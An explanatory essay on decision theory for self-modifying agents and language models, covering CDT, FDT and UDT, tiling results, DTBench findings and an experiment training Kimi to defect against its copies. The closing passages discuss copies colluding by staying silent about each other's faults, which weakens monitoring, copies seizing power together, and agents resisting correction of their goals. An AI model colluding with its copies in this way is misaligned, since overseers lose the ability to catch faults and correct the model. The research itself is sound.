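Suppose a CDT agent is going to play the twin prisoner's dilemma, and someone offers to rewrite it so that it cooperates with its copy but keeps the same utility function. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, whether the agent accepts depends on when it gets the offer.

If the copy doesn't exist yet, the agent accepts the rewrite. Whoever makes the copy will copy the rewritten program, so the rewrite causes both players to cooperate, and the agent gets 1. Without the rewrite, both would defect and the agent would get 0. It would therefore give up any amount less than 1 to be rewritten.

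Now suppose the copy already exists and both players receive the offer. The agent's answer has no causal effect on the copy's, so CDT recommends refusing for the same reason it recommends defecting. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect. In the table, *c* is again the agent's credence that the copy will cooperate.

| When the offer comes | Value of accepting under CDT | Value of refusing under CDT | Choice |
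|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copy exists | 1 | 0 | Accept |
| After the copy exists | 2*c* − 1 | 2*c* | Refuse |

An agent that doesn't know whether the copy exists can average the two cases. If *s* is the probability that the copying is still to come, the advantage of accepting is *s* − (1 − *s*), or −1 + 2*s*, which is the usual formula with *s* in place of *r*. CDT can recommend cooperation because the rewrite may causally affect what the copy does.

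The case for accepting also assumes that both players receive the same input. If the program could tell the original from the copy, and the agent cared only about the original's payoff, CDT would recommend a rewrite that made the copy cooperate and the original defect, giving the original a payoff of 2.

The agent has the same utility function before and after the copying. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of supposing that it takes a given act its "optimization target". Under CDT, this target changes over time even though the preferences stay fixed, because each new choice takes a later state of the world as given.

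A CDT agent may therefore pay to constrain its later self, which may then pay to remove the constraint. Yudkowsky gives an example from Newcomb's problem in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*. Before the predictor arrives, a CDT agent might pay an assistant $100 to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot the agent if it takes both boxes. Once the prediction has been made, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believed the predictor had foreseen this and left the second box empty.

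### What CDT turns into

Son-of-CDT is the procedure a CDT agent would choose to rewrite itself into. Yudkowsky imagines a CDT agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. If the predictor scans its program at 8am, the agent wants its future self to take one box, because the rewrite will affect what the scan finds. If the predictor scanned the program at 6am, the agent wants its future self to take both boxes, even if the predictor used that scan to work out exactly how the agent would rewrite itself.

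Son-of-CDT likewise cooperates with a copy made after 7am and defects against one made before, even if the older copy rewrote itself at 7am to follow the identical procedure. Yudkowsky describes Son-of-CDT as using logical decision theory (the family that includes FDT and UDT) for correlations formed after 7am and CDT for those formed earlier.

The time of copying is only a rough guide to whether the successor will cooperate. Suppose an agent rewrites itself at 7am, and at 8am someone makes a copy from a backup saved at 6am. The rewrite had no effect on the backup, so the agent at 7am has no causal reason to want its successor to cooperate with that copy. Son-of-CDT cooperates when the other player's behaviour is an effect of the rewrite, which usually means the other player is a copy of the rewritten program or has read it.

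Soares and Fallenstein use a case called retro-blackmail to show the drawback of this. An AI system has made a fortune on the stock market. An honest researcher, who can predict what a program will do by studying its code, has obtained the system's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher is risk-averse and will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this and has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

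If the original program would use this chance to become a system that never pays, the researcher can predict that and won't release the virus. But CDT recommends against the rewrite. The researcher's prediction is based on the original code, which the system can no longer affect, so the rewrite can't causally prevent the release. If the virus is released, a system that refuses to pay loses at least $150 million instead of $100 million. If the loss is exactly $150 million and the probability of release is *q*, avoiding the rewrite is worth $50 million × *q* under CDT. A CDT system that was certain of the release might pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

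Rewriting itself earlier would not help, because even at the first moment of its existence the system can't change what its original code was. Son-of-CDT therefore refuses to pay a blackmailer who reads the rewritten program, but still pays one who works from the original. FDT and UDT recommend refusing both, because under these theories the researcher's prediction depends on the same function as the system's own choice. This difference is the main argument that CDT does not turn into either of them. It costs the agent money only if somebody knows its original program or can reconstruct it.

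### When a CDT agent would accept FDT

A CDT agent might still adopt FDT, because Son-of-CDT may not be available. Suppose the agent can only stay as it is or replace itself with a plain FDT successor that has the same utility function. It expects *m* games against copies of the successor and *n* games against copies that already exist, and it expects the successor to cooperate in all of them.

CDT holds the older copies' moves fixed, so the agent calculates that the successor would gain 1 in each of the *m* games and lose 1 in each of the *n* games. The agent accepts if *m* is greater than *n*. If Son-of-CDT were also available, the agent would prefer it, because it gains *m* and loses nothing. The exception for older copies avoids a loss of *n*, so the agent would still choose plain FDT if building the exception into its program reduced its payoff by more than *n*.

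This means that a CDT agent could choose to become an FDT agent. The retro-blackmail argument shows only which successor ranks highest under CDT, and the successor an agent gets depends on the options available. But the CDT agent would still regard the successor's cooperation with older copies as a loss, which it accepts in exchange for gains elsewhere.

The order of the offers matters too. Suppose the older copies have also become FDT agents, and all of them then get the chance to add the exception. Each would decline, because it would expect the others to make the same choice. A CDT agent that first adopted plain FDT could therefore end up permanently different from one that switched directly to Son-of-CDT, though both started with the same rule and the same values.

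### Which theories would keep themselves

An EDT agent has no reason to change its decision theory in the plain twin dilemma, since it already cooperates with both old and new copies. In counterfactual mugging, however, an EDT agent that knows about the deal before the coin toss values a policy of paying at $4,950, so it would rewrite itself to pay. After seeing tails, it would refuse both to pay and to rewrite itself. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* calls the result of the rewrite a "Son of" the original theory, in which the agent commits to act in future as it would now wish to have committed itself. Such an agent would pay on later tosses but not on a toss whose result it already knew when it made the commitment.

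UDT already follows the policy that looked best from the start, so it should not need such commitments. FDT also evaluates policies in these cases, and Yudkowsky and Soares call it "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems". For example, an FDT agent that receives a blackmail letter would not want to switch to CDT temporarily in order to pay. When it supposes that its function returns "refuse", it also supposes that the blackmailer foresaw this and never sent the letter.

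The restriction to fair problems is necessary. If someone punishes FDT agents regardless of what those agents do, an FDT agent has a good reason to adopt a different decision theory. Any theory would recommend its own replacement if the penalty for following it were large enough.

A theory deserves little credit merely for recommending itself. Yudkowsky gives the example of Alphabetical Decision Theory, which always recommends the option that comes first in the alphabet. It would therefore recommend itself over causal decision theory and logical decision theory.

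Causalists can also accept that CDT recommends its own replacement. They can treat CDT as a standard for judging acts and say that rewriting oneself sometimes meets that standard. Joyce, whom Yudkowsky quotes, imagines a two-boxer who wishes she were the kind of person who takes one box but still thinks she was right to take both.

### Proofs that an agent would leave itself alone

Mathematicians who study self-modification say that a property "tiles" if agents that have it are not motivated to change it, so that it repeats over time like tiles across a floor. Early work considered agents that act only on what they can prove. To trust a successor with the same axioms, such an agent needs to prove that whatever the successor proves will be true. Löb's theorem implies that the agent cannot prove this if its axioms are consistent. *Tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle.

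Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, avoid the obstacle by considering agents that maximise expected utility rather than search for proofs. They give what they call mathematical sketches for UDT 1.1 and Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0.

The result for UDT 1.1 assumes only that a policy's utility is determined by its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that behaves the same way without it. A robot that would rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to do so, then act as the rewired robot would. Both policies therefore have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

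Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because an agent that has chosen every future response in advance doesn't have to trust its later self to choose anything. Real agents have to think about situations as they arise, so a useful theorem should cover an agent that can't predict exactly what its successor will do.

UDT 1.0 is closer to this, because it chooses one response at a time. But its failures to coordinate with itself, as when it asks for $10 instead of $20, give it a motive to become UDT 1.1. One version of the theorem simply assumes that no such problem arises. A more informative version proves that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act under five assumptions:

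- Each self-modification changes the response to just one other observation, and can't force further self-modifications.
- Rewriting oneself to give a certain response is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite oneself and giving that response anyway.
- When the agent considers two choices together, it expects "whatever turns out to be best" to be worth at least as much as the best specific pair of acts.
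- The agent is certain that the act it would pick for one observation is also part of the best combination with its act for the other.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which acts that will lead to.

The assumption about "whatever turns out to be best" is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that the proof tolerates some error. If the agent undervalues its future choice by at most *ε*, a self-modifying act can look better than the alternatives by at most *ε*. The document also argues that the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, given further conditions on how it learns and how its choices are related.

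Even in a fair environment, an agent can have a reason to change itself. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* describes an agent that will get a reward for doing the hamster dance but isn't sure it remembers the steps. Another policy would perform them correctly. The agent has a reason to adopt that policy unless it can compute the policy's next move, in which case it could copy the move and stay as it is.

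Nobody has yet proved a comparable theorem for a UDT agent with realistic limits on its thinking. A UDT agent does what it would have committed to at the start, but if its computing power is limited, its beliefs at that point can be almost arbitrary because it hasn't had time to think. Demski and colleagues conjecture that additional constraints on its beliefs would solve this. The existing theorems also rule out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an indifferent agent might still modify itself.

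### Rewriting, persuasion and training

These results all concern an agent that judges a rewrite by its current rule. An agent could also change its rule because an argument persuades it, or someone else could alter the agent. The agent's utility function is protected differently in each case.

When a realistic agent rewrites itself, it chooses a successor that it expects to score well on its current utility function. That successor usually has the same function, but not always. Omohundro mentions that an agent might add a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even when doing so harms the agent itself, and then reveal this desire to deter attacks. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an AI might change its utility function to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. They think AIs with different goals might end up with nearly the same utility function in a highly competitive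 environment.

The twin dilemma is another exception. Before the copying, a CDT agent could switch to a rule that cooperates with copies, or it could keep CDT and start valuing the other player's payoff at 0.6 of its own. Either change makes both players cooperate and gives the agent 1 by its original utility function, so an agent that expects only this one game has no reason to prefer the change that preserves its values. Suppose it also expects games in which a coin chooses the other player's move. With the altruistic values, it would cooperate in those games too and lose 1 each time, so it has a reason to change its rule and keep its values.

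The agent also has to predict correctly what the rewrite will do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) finds limits on how well a program can verify that a proposed change to itself is an improvement. These limits come from programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions, and better approximate tests don't remove them. The paper's remedy is to restrict the agent to a finite set of proposed changes and bounded evaluations of them.

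An agent can also be persuaded to change its decision theory without judging the new theory by the old one. Wei Dai has suggested that an AI should choose its decision theory by doing philosophy, as people do, and be motivated to follow its conclusions. A CDT agent that took arguments about rationality seriously apart from their expected payoff might become convinced that cooperating with an older copy is rational, although the change would be irrational under CDT. An agent governed entirely by CDT might avoid listening to such arguments, since it would expect to lose 1 by being persuadable after the copying.

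An agent that is open to philosophical argument may revise its views about what is worth wanting as well as about how to choose, and no theorem guarantees that it will keep its values. A designer could try to let the agent reconsider its decision rule while keeping its utility function fixed, since an argument about how to choose need not affect what the agent wants. But the line between rule and values is unclear in places. Updatelessness, for example, can be described either as a rule or as concern for what would have happened. Dai thinks that nobody yet understands philosophy well enough to specify how an AI should do it, and that an AI might do it badly. Yudkowsky has doubted that designers could reliably get an AI to answer a philosophical question they don't know how to answer themselves.

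Training can change an agent whether or not the agent would choose the change under its current decision rule or utility function. Everitt and colleagues model only the changes an agent makes to itself. They note that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function, but such resistance may fail. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the formal results on goal preservation as conditional results for idealised agents. It also cites experiments in which alignment-related outcomes shifted over a limited sequence of updates.

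Rewarding a model for cooperating with its copies doesn't determine why it cooperates. The reward is the same whether the model changes its decision rule, starts to care about the copy or just forms a habit. Unless the designers store the utility function separately and leave it out of training, training doesn't ensure that only the decision rule changes. They would have to test the trained model's values directly, for instance by letting a coin choose the copy's move.

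## How the decision theory of language models has shifted

A language model learns whatever decision rule it follows from its training text and from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that scored well. Developers don't write the rule into the model or store its utilities in a separate file. The reinforcement learning algorithm can favour one decision theory over another without anyone intending it.

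### What reinforcement learning settles on

The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that rewards depend on the situation and the act. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied cases in which rewards also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each act. They give the example of self-driving cars. If a car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers can't tell which days those are, so careful driving looks well worth the extra time. Once drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they cut in front of these cars, which removes some of the benefit of driving carefully.

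In their version of Newcomb's problem, the certain box is worth 5 and the other box is worth 10 if it is full. The predictor knows the agent's policy. If the agent takes only the uncertain box with probability *p*, then that box is full with probability *p*. On average:

- taking one box earns 10*p*
- taking both boxes earns 10*p* + 5
- the policy as a whole earns *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

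The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But at any fixed value of *p*, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

Bell and colleagues consider "value-based" algorithms, which estimate how much each act earns and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, every act it still takes must be the best available given that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would get 15 by taking both. The only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which earns 5.

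The result also holds in the twin prisoner's dilemma. When the other player in a symmetric game follows the agent's own policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players using it are in a Nash equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect. The algorithm compares acts while holding the policy fixed, so the dependence *r* is 0 in its comparison, as under CDT.

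Training doesn't always produce the behaviour CDT recommends. An agent that stops experimenting may keep taking one box because it never learns what taking both would earn. In some problems, including versions of the one in which Death predicts where a man will flee, certain agents never settle on a policy. The proofs also don't cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model's probabilities directly and which developers often use to train language models.

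Other ways of learning can favour cooperation. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work in which the learner assigns values to whole policies instead of single acts, and usually ends up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility. Evolutionary methods might also favour cooperation. If an experimenter made many variants of a model, had each play against an exact copy of itself and kept the highest scorers, the cooperative variants could be the ones kept.

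### When an overseer gives the score

In some training, an overseer, who may be a person or another model, scores what the agent did. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that such a system contains two decision theories. The agent uses one to work out which act will get the best score, and the overseer may use another to decide what score the act deserves. Which one determines the system's behaviour depends on what the overseer looks at.

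In Newcomb's problem, suppose an overseer scores the agent after seeing only which boxes it took. An overseer who follows EDT gives a higher score for taking one box, so even a CDT agent takes one, because its choice causes its score. An overseer who follows CDT gives a score $1,000 higher for taking both boxes, so even an EDT agent takes both. But if the overseer counts the money first and bases the score on that alone, the agent's choice depends on its own theory, so an EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both.

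The same thing can happen in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an overseer sees only one copy's move, assumes the other copy made the same one, and gives a score of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. A CDT agent that wants a high score will cooperate, and an observer who thought it wanted points in the game would wrongly conclude that it followed EDT.

Oesterheld assumes that the agent already understands its situation and follows either CDT or EDT. He leaves open which theory, if any, describes the agents that current algorithms produce. Mallen (2026), in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, partly answers this for models that want reward on their current task. Rewarding CDT-like behaviour doesn't by itself make a model follow CDT elsewhere, since the model could behave that way in training while keeping a different decision rule. But a model that cares only about its current reward has no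 reason to protect its rule for later. If it gave up reward now because doing so was evidence of reward in other episodes, training would gradually remove that tendency.

Mallen therefore expects reward-seeking models to act according to CDT, though not necessarily to defend it. A model might praise EDT in a philosophical discussion because it expected a reward for doing so. It might also change its decision theory after long reflection.

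Developers could get such models to cooperate by giving each copy the total of both copies' points. With the payoffs used here, cooperating then adds 2 − 1 = 1 to an agent's reward whatever the other copy does, so an agent following CDT would cooperate. One reader saw this as a way of building EDT into the training. Mallen replied that it changes the reward structure, not the decision theory. If the model's values come to match what the training rewards, then pooling the points changes those values, and the model's cooperation is no evidence of which decision theory it follows.

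### A benchmark for decision theory

The main evidence about existing models comes from DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them, and a second expert checked every answer. The 407 capability questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given situation, have correct answers, and random guessing would score 40%. The other 130 questions are about attitudes, such as whether the model itself recommends taking one box, and have no agreed right answer.

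Oesterheld and colleagues published the dataset in 2024 and found that models that answer more of the capability questions correctly also tend to choose the EDT answer over the CDT answer on the attitude questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share weights but have different safeguards, reports the same pattern in recent Claude models. Anthropic had also found it earlier that year when testing Claude Opus 4.7.

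The benchmark's developers later compared the pattern across companies. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line.

| Share of EDT answers compared with | Claude models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Score on DTBench's capability questions | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Score on TextArena, a separate measure of capability | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Release date | 0.97 (flagship models only) | 0.45 |

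The correlation with DTBench capability was 0.8 across all the models tested and 0.78 without Anthropic's. So the trend doesn't depend on the Claude models, though it is unusually neat among them. For the flagship Claude models, release date predicts the answers about as well as capability does, so anything else that Anthropic changed steadily from one model to the next could explain the trend equally well.

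The developers grouped capability and attitude questions about the same scenario, and found that a model's general ability helped to predict its choice there even after accounting for how well it understood the scenario. This is evidence against the explanation that all models lean towards EDT to the same degree and the more capable ones are simply better at working out what it recommends. If that were right, general ability should not have improved the prediction.

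The trend is across different models, so it doesn't show any one agent switching from CDT to EDT. A newer Claude model may also have different utilities from an older one, and DTBench doesn't measure them. To conclude that only the decision rule differs, we would need to know that two separately trained models have the same utilities.

Anthropic's second result comes closer to holding values fixed. Anthropic varied how much each model reasoned before answering, without changing the weights or any values they contain, and found that both capability and agreement with EDT rose with more reasoning. But extra reasoning may only help a model apply a rule it already had, which would change its answers without changing its decision theory. The benchmark's developers also looked at reasoning effort in the newest models and found the results too noisy to be very informative, because those models don't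 get much better at the capability questions when they reason for longer.

### EDT, FDT or the expected answer

EDT and FDT recommend the same thing on most DTBench questions, so a rise in EDT answers could equally be a rise in FDT answers. When people ask models directly which theory they prefer, the answer is usually FDT or UDT rather than ordinary EDT.

Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT recommended the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not with EDT, and it chose the FDT answer 10 times. It therefore followed its own reading of FDT in 100 of 102 cases. Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends on these questions, so this figure measures the model's consistency with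 its own analysis, not whether the analysis was right.

One of the 12 was a version of XOR blackmail in which the agent could pay $100 million on receiving a letter about a possible $150 million scandal. Mythos 5 refused, arguing that paying would be "managing the news". It also recognised the case from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled which answer they defended and noted that this was the expected one. Anthropic says that the model's awareness of being evaluated may partly explain such choices.

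Some of the remaining disagreements with EDT don't fit FDT either. One of the benchmark's developers looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. In 13 of them, EDT, its updateless version and FDT all recommended the same answer, so favouring one of these theories over another can't explain Opus's choices. One of the 13 has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem. Opus chose the equivalent of not smoking, while FDT and EDT with a tickle defence both recommend the opposite.

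The developer had set aside another 16 answers because their questions also tested something else. In one question, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will learn to follow CDT, and Opus was asked whether the assistant must warn her. Opus said no, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who favours EDT might also say no if they thought an assistant had no duty to mention it.

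Models also seem to defer to experts. A person who asked models a separate set of philosophical questions found that their answers changed a great deal when the prompt told them to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about their own position. Claude Fable 5 took both boxes under the ordinary wording and one box with the added instruction. The weights were the same both times, and the instruction had nothing to do with how much money is worth. A model that gives the answer it believes most philosophers would give is reporting a belief about philosophers, and this may have little to do with how it would act against a copy of itself.

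Deference can also lead models to say they favour FDT. The theory is obscure, and people who bring it up tend to like it. A commenter on the Kimi experiment, described below, suggested that models which say they favour FDT may be giving the answer they expect users to want. On this view, a single model can play many characters with different decision theories, and the prompt affects which one answers.

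### Whether the trend is value drift

When the benchmark's developers published the correlations, one reader asked whether these proved that the values of released models can drift as a side effect of training for capability. The reader found it implausible that every company had deliberately trained its models to favour EDT. The reader thought this change was mostly harmless or even good, but worried that models could be drifting in the same way towards values nobody would endorse.

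Another reader denied that the results were evidence of value drift. This reader thought that CDT is "objectively wrong", so models that move away from it are becoming less confused about decision theory. Testing for value drift would need different questions.

The first reader treats a preference for EDT as a value, which makes sense if values include standards for how one ought to choose. The preference is not a value if values are utilities assigned to complete outcomes, and the benchmark doesn't measure those utilities. The second reader is right that other questions are needed, but causalists dispute the claim that CDT is a mistake. The trend would exist whichever theory was correct. It shows that attitudes to decision theory have changed across generations of models, apparently without anyone planning it, but not whether the models' utilities have changed too.

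Nobody has established the cause of the shift. Readers suggested that Anthropic might train its models on more text from LessWrong, the online forum where FDT and UDT developed, or on text influenced by it. Other companies' models might then pick up the same leanings from training on Claude's answers. Another suggestion was that training models to work in groups favours cooperation. If the LessWrong explanation is right, models may have picked up that community's views about decision theory together with its views about what matters, and the two would be hard to separate.

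### Training Kimi to defect

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, published in August 2026, describes an experiment that changed one model's attitudes on purpose. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, Kimi K2.6 was one of the six models that went from full defection to full cooperation as stated similarity rose.

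The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a single game against another instance of the same model with the same weights and the same prompt. Many used the payoffs in this reference. In one, two vendors at a one-day fair must each either keep their standard price, which counts as cooperating, or cut it. Other prompts were stranger, such as one that asked for a haiku, where mentioning a river counted as cooperating. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

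At each of 70 training steps, Kimi made 16 attempts at every prompt, or 35,840 in total. The researchers scored each attempt by the average payoff its move would earn against the other 15 attempts at the same prompt. They reinforced attempts that scored above the average of all 16 and discouraged those that scored below it.

Suppose Kimi cooperates 90% of the time. In a large group, a cooperator earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and a defector earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. The group average is 0.9.

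| Attempts | Share of the group | Average score | Score minus the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 90% | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Defect | 10% | 1.8 | +0.9 |

Defectors score 1 more than cooperators whatever the cooperation rate, so training makes defection more likely. This is the same advantage that defecting has under CDT. In a group of 16 the gap is slightly larger, at 17/15, because an attempt doesn't play against itself, so each cooperator meets one fewer cooperator than each defector does. If all 16 attempts make the same move, they all score the same and the group has no effect on training.

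The average score of the whole group equals the cooperation rate, so it falls towards 0 as Kimi learns to defect. According to the researchers, the algorithm still improves the model's play against a fixed opponent. In the example above, the original model earns 0.9 against itself, and a model that always defects would earn 1.8 against the original. The defecting model gets 0 only when it meets another copy that has also learned to defect. The researchers were replying to a reader who thought the falling score meant the algorithm was badly broken, since training is supposed to raise the score.

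Defectors would still score higher than cooperators if the group's average were not subtracted, so training would still favour them on average, but with more random variation. A different standard algorithm would probably not have prevented the result.

In some of the prompts, a lone defector got 10 instead of 2, which makes them a less clean test. If two copies each cooperate with probability *t* and choose independently, each gets 9*t* − 8*t*² on average. This peaks at about 2.53 when *t* is 9/16, compared with 1 if both always cooperate. An FDT agent that could set its rate would therefore defect fairly often in these games, but not always, because then both copies would get 0.

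Kimi's written reasoning on the market-stall prompt shows the change. At the first training step, it weighed the dominance argument against Hofstadter's superrationality and decided to hold its price because the other vendor would do whatever it did. It still held its price halfway through training. At the last step, it noted that its copy would reason identically and that both would do better by holding, but it still slashed its price because its choice could not influence one made at the same time.

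### What changed in Kimi's attitudes

The researchers then asked the trained model about decision theory in general. In 1,000 samples, it named CDT as the correct theory 3.4 times as often as before the training. Its other answers mostly favoured FDT, UDT and similar theories over EDT itself. For comparison, the researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and each named FDT all 100 times.

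On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. One more moved from neither theory to CDT. On balance, about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT changed sides, so most of them stayed where they were. The 24 covered various kinds of question:

| Subject of the question | Answers that moved from EDT to CDT |
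|---|---|
| Several parties | 8 |
| A predictor | 7 |
| A prisoner's dilemma against a copy | 3 |
| A stag hunt, in which players gain if they all cooperate | 3 |
| Abstract questions about decision theory | 3 |

After training, Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly. The researchers saw at most a very small drop, which was hard to distinguish from random variation. Kimi therefore hadn't simply forgotten what the theories recommend.

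The trained model's verdict on cooperation still depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi said yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. When they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem, it said yes in 0 of 20 samples both before and after training. Its reasoning suggests that it persuaded itself to agree with most of the forum that cooperation is rational.

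One benchmark question mentions a 2013 survey in which LessWrong users favoured taking one box by about nine to one, and asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Kimi chose CDT 11.8% of the time before training and 25.4% afterwards. In some samples where the trained model chose CDT, it dismissed the forum's users as amateurs, but the untrained model sometimes did this too. Training didn't seem to make Kimi more hostile to the forum in general. It called the users systematically overconfident in 58 of 100 samples after training, down from 80 before.

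### Whether Kimi's values stayed fixed

The payoffs in the prompts stayed the same throughout training, but the researchers didn't measure Kimi's own values before and after, and the payoffs may not match those values. The market-stall prompt doesn't instruct Kimi to maximise its own points, so Kimi could have started out valuing the other vendor's profits as well. Training could have made Kimi less concerned about its copy, less inclined to treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, or more likely to pick the option with the highest number beside it.

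The questions about predictors are the best evidence of a change in the decision rule. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, nobody else's welfare is at stake, so a model that merely cared less about its copies would have no new reason to take both boxes. Kimi's answers to the open-ended question also suggest such a change. In the market-stall example, Kimi's reasoning suggests that it still expected its copy to think as it did, so a lower credence that their choices would match is not the obvious explanation there.

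But these are statements about which theory Kimi favours, and a model can endorse a theory without using it. Text about decision theory often links defection with CDT, so a model that has learned to defect might defend CDT because defectors usually do. The results fit a partial change of decision rule better than a pure change of values, but they don't exclude a change in both.

One reader who generally prefers FDT thought it should recommend defecting in this set-up. Its recommendation depends on the model's goal. If Kimi's goal were to get the points described in the prompt, FDT would favour at least some cooperation. If its goal were to get the reinforcement, which depends on beating the group's average, a group of cooperators and a group of defectors would each get 0, and FDT would give no reason to prefer cooperating.

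The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They used a very simple environment designed to produce it with few resources. They think it very unlikely that companies will train released models on games that copy the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. More realistic training with several agents might have a similar effect, and there could be far more such training, but the effect might also be much weaker and noisier. Training a model to have the desired attitudes might easily reverse the change. The researchers have no good estimate of the effect's size in practice, and they propose that one team try to produce it more realistically while another tries to prevent it.

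The experiment seems to conflict with the trend in released models, which have moved away from CDT. One of DTBench's developers thinks companies have not yet done much of the relevant kind of training. A company that wants its models to work together has a reason to reward cooperation between copies, which could push attitudes away from CDT. One commenter expected this to favour EDT, FDT and UDT, because they are the main theories a model has already learned that recommend cooperating with a copy. Another thought a model could just as easily learn to consider what its developer would want, and so cooperate without a settled view about Newcomb's problem.

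### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would measure the model's utilities, credences and choices separately, before and after training, using both real rewards and hypothetical questions. The table shows the expected results of four possible effects of training, each occurring alone, for a model that at first cooperates with its copy. In the second column, a coin flip determines the copy's move, so the model's choice provides no evidence about it.

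| What training changed | Cooperation with the copy | Cooperation when a coin chooses the copy's move | Odds accepted on a bet that the copies will match | Choice in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule, from EDT to CDT | Falls | Same | Same | Moves to two boxes |
| Concern for the copy | Falls | Falls | Same | Same |
| Belief that the copies match | Falls | Same | Get worse | Same |
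| Habit of choosing the defecting option | Falls | Falls | Same | Same |

The Kimi experiment fills the first column and, through the benchmark, a hypothetical version of the last. The second column is informative only if the model sometimes cooperates with the coin before training, since otherwise its cooperation can't fall. The experimenter could also use a dictator game, worded unlike the training games, to distinguish less concern from a habit.

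Training a second copy of Kimi on the same payoffs, but against opponents whose moves come from a fixed random source, would help to identify the cause. Defecting against these opponents also earns 1 more, and every decision theory recommends it for a selfish player. If the second model came to favour CDT as strongly as the first, the change would have come from practice at defecting or at using the dominance argument. If only the first model changed, playing against copies would be the more likely cause.

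Measuring values alone would not be enough to predict how copies will behave towards each other. Suppose two copies of a model review each other's work, and each finds a fault in the other's. Reporting the fault gives the reviewer 1 point and takes 2 from the other copy. Staying silent is the cooperative move in this twin prisoner's dilemma, because each copy is 1 point worse off if both report than if both stay silent. Two selfish CDT copies report each other, while two selfish EDT copies that expect to make the same choice stay silent. A test of what they want would give the same result for all four.

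Anthropic gives a similar reason for testing decision theory. Models that lean towards EDT might cooperate with one another without communicating, which could make them harder to use as monitors of their own copies, though it might also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them. The researchers who trained Kimi suggest that copies following CDT might find some ways of seizing power together harder, but might also be more likely to fight each other over territory inside a company's systems.
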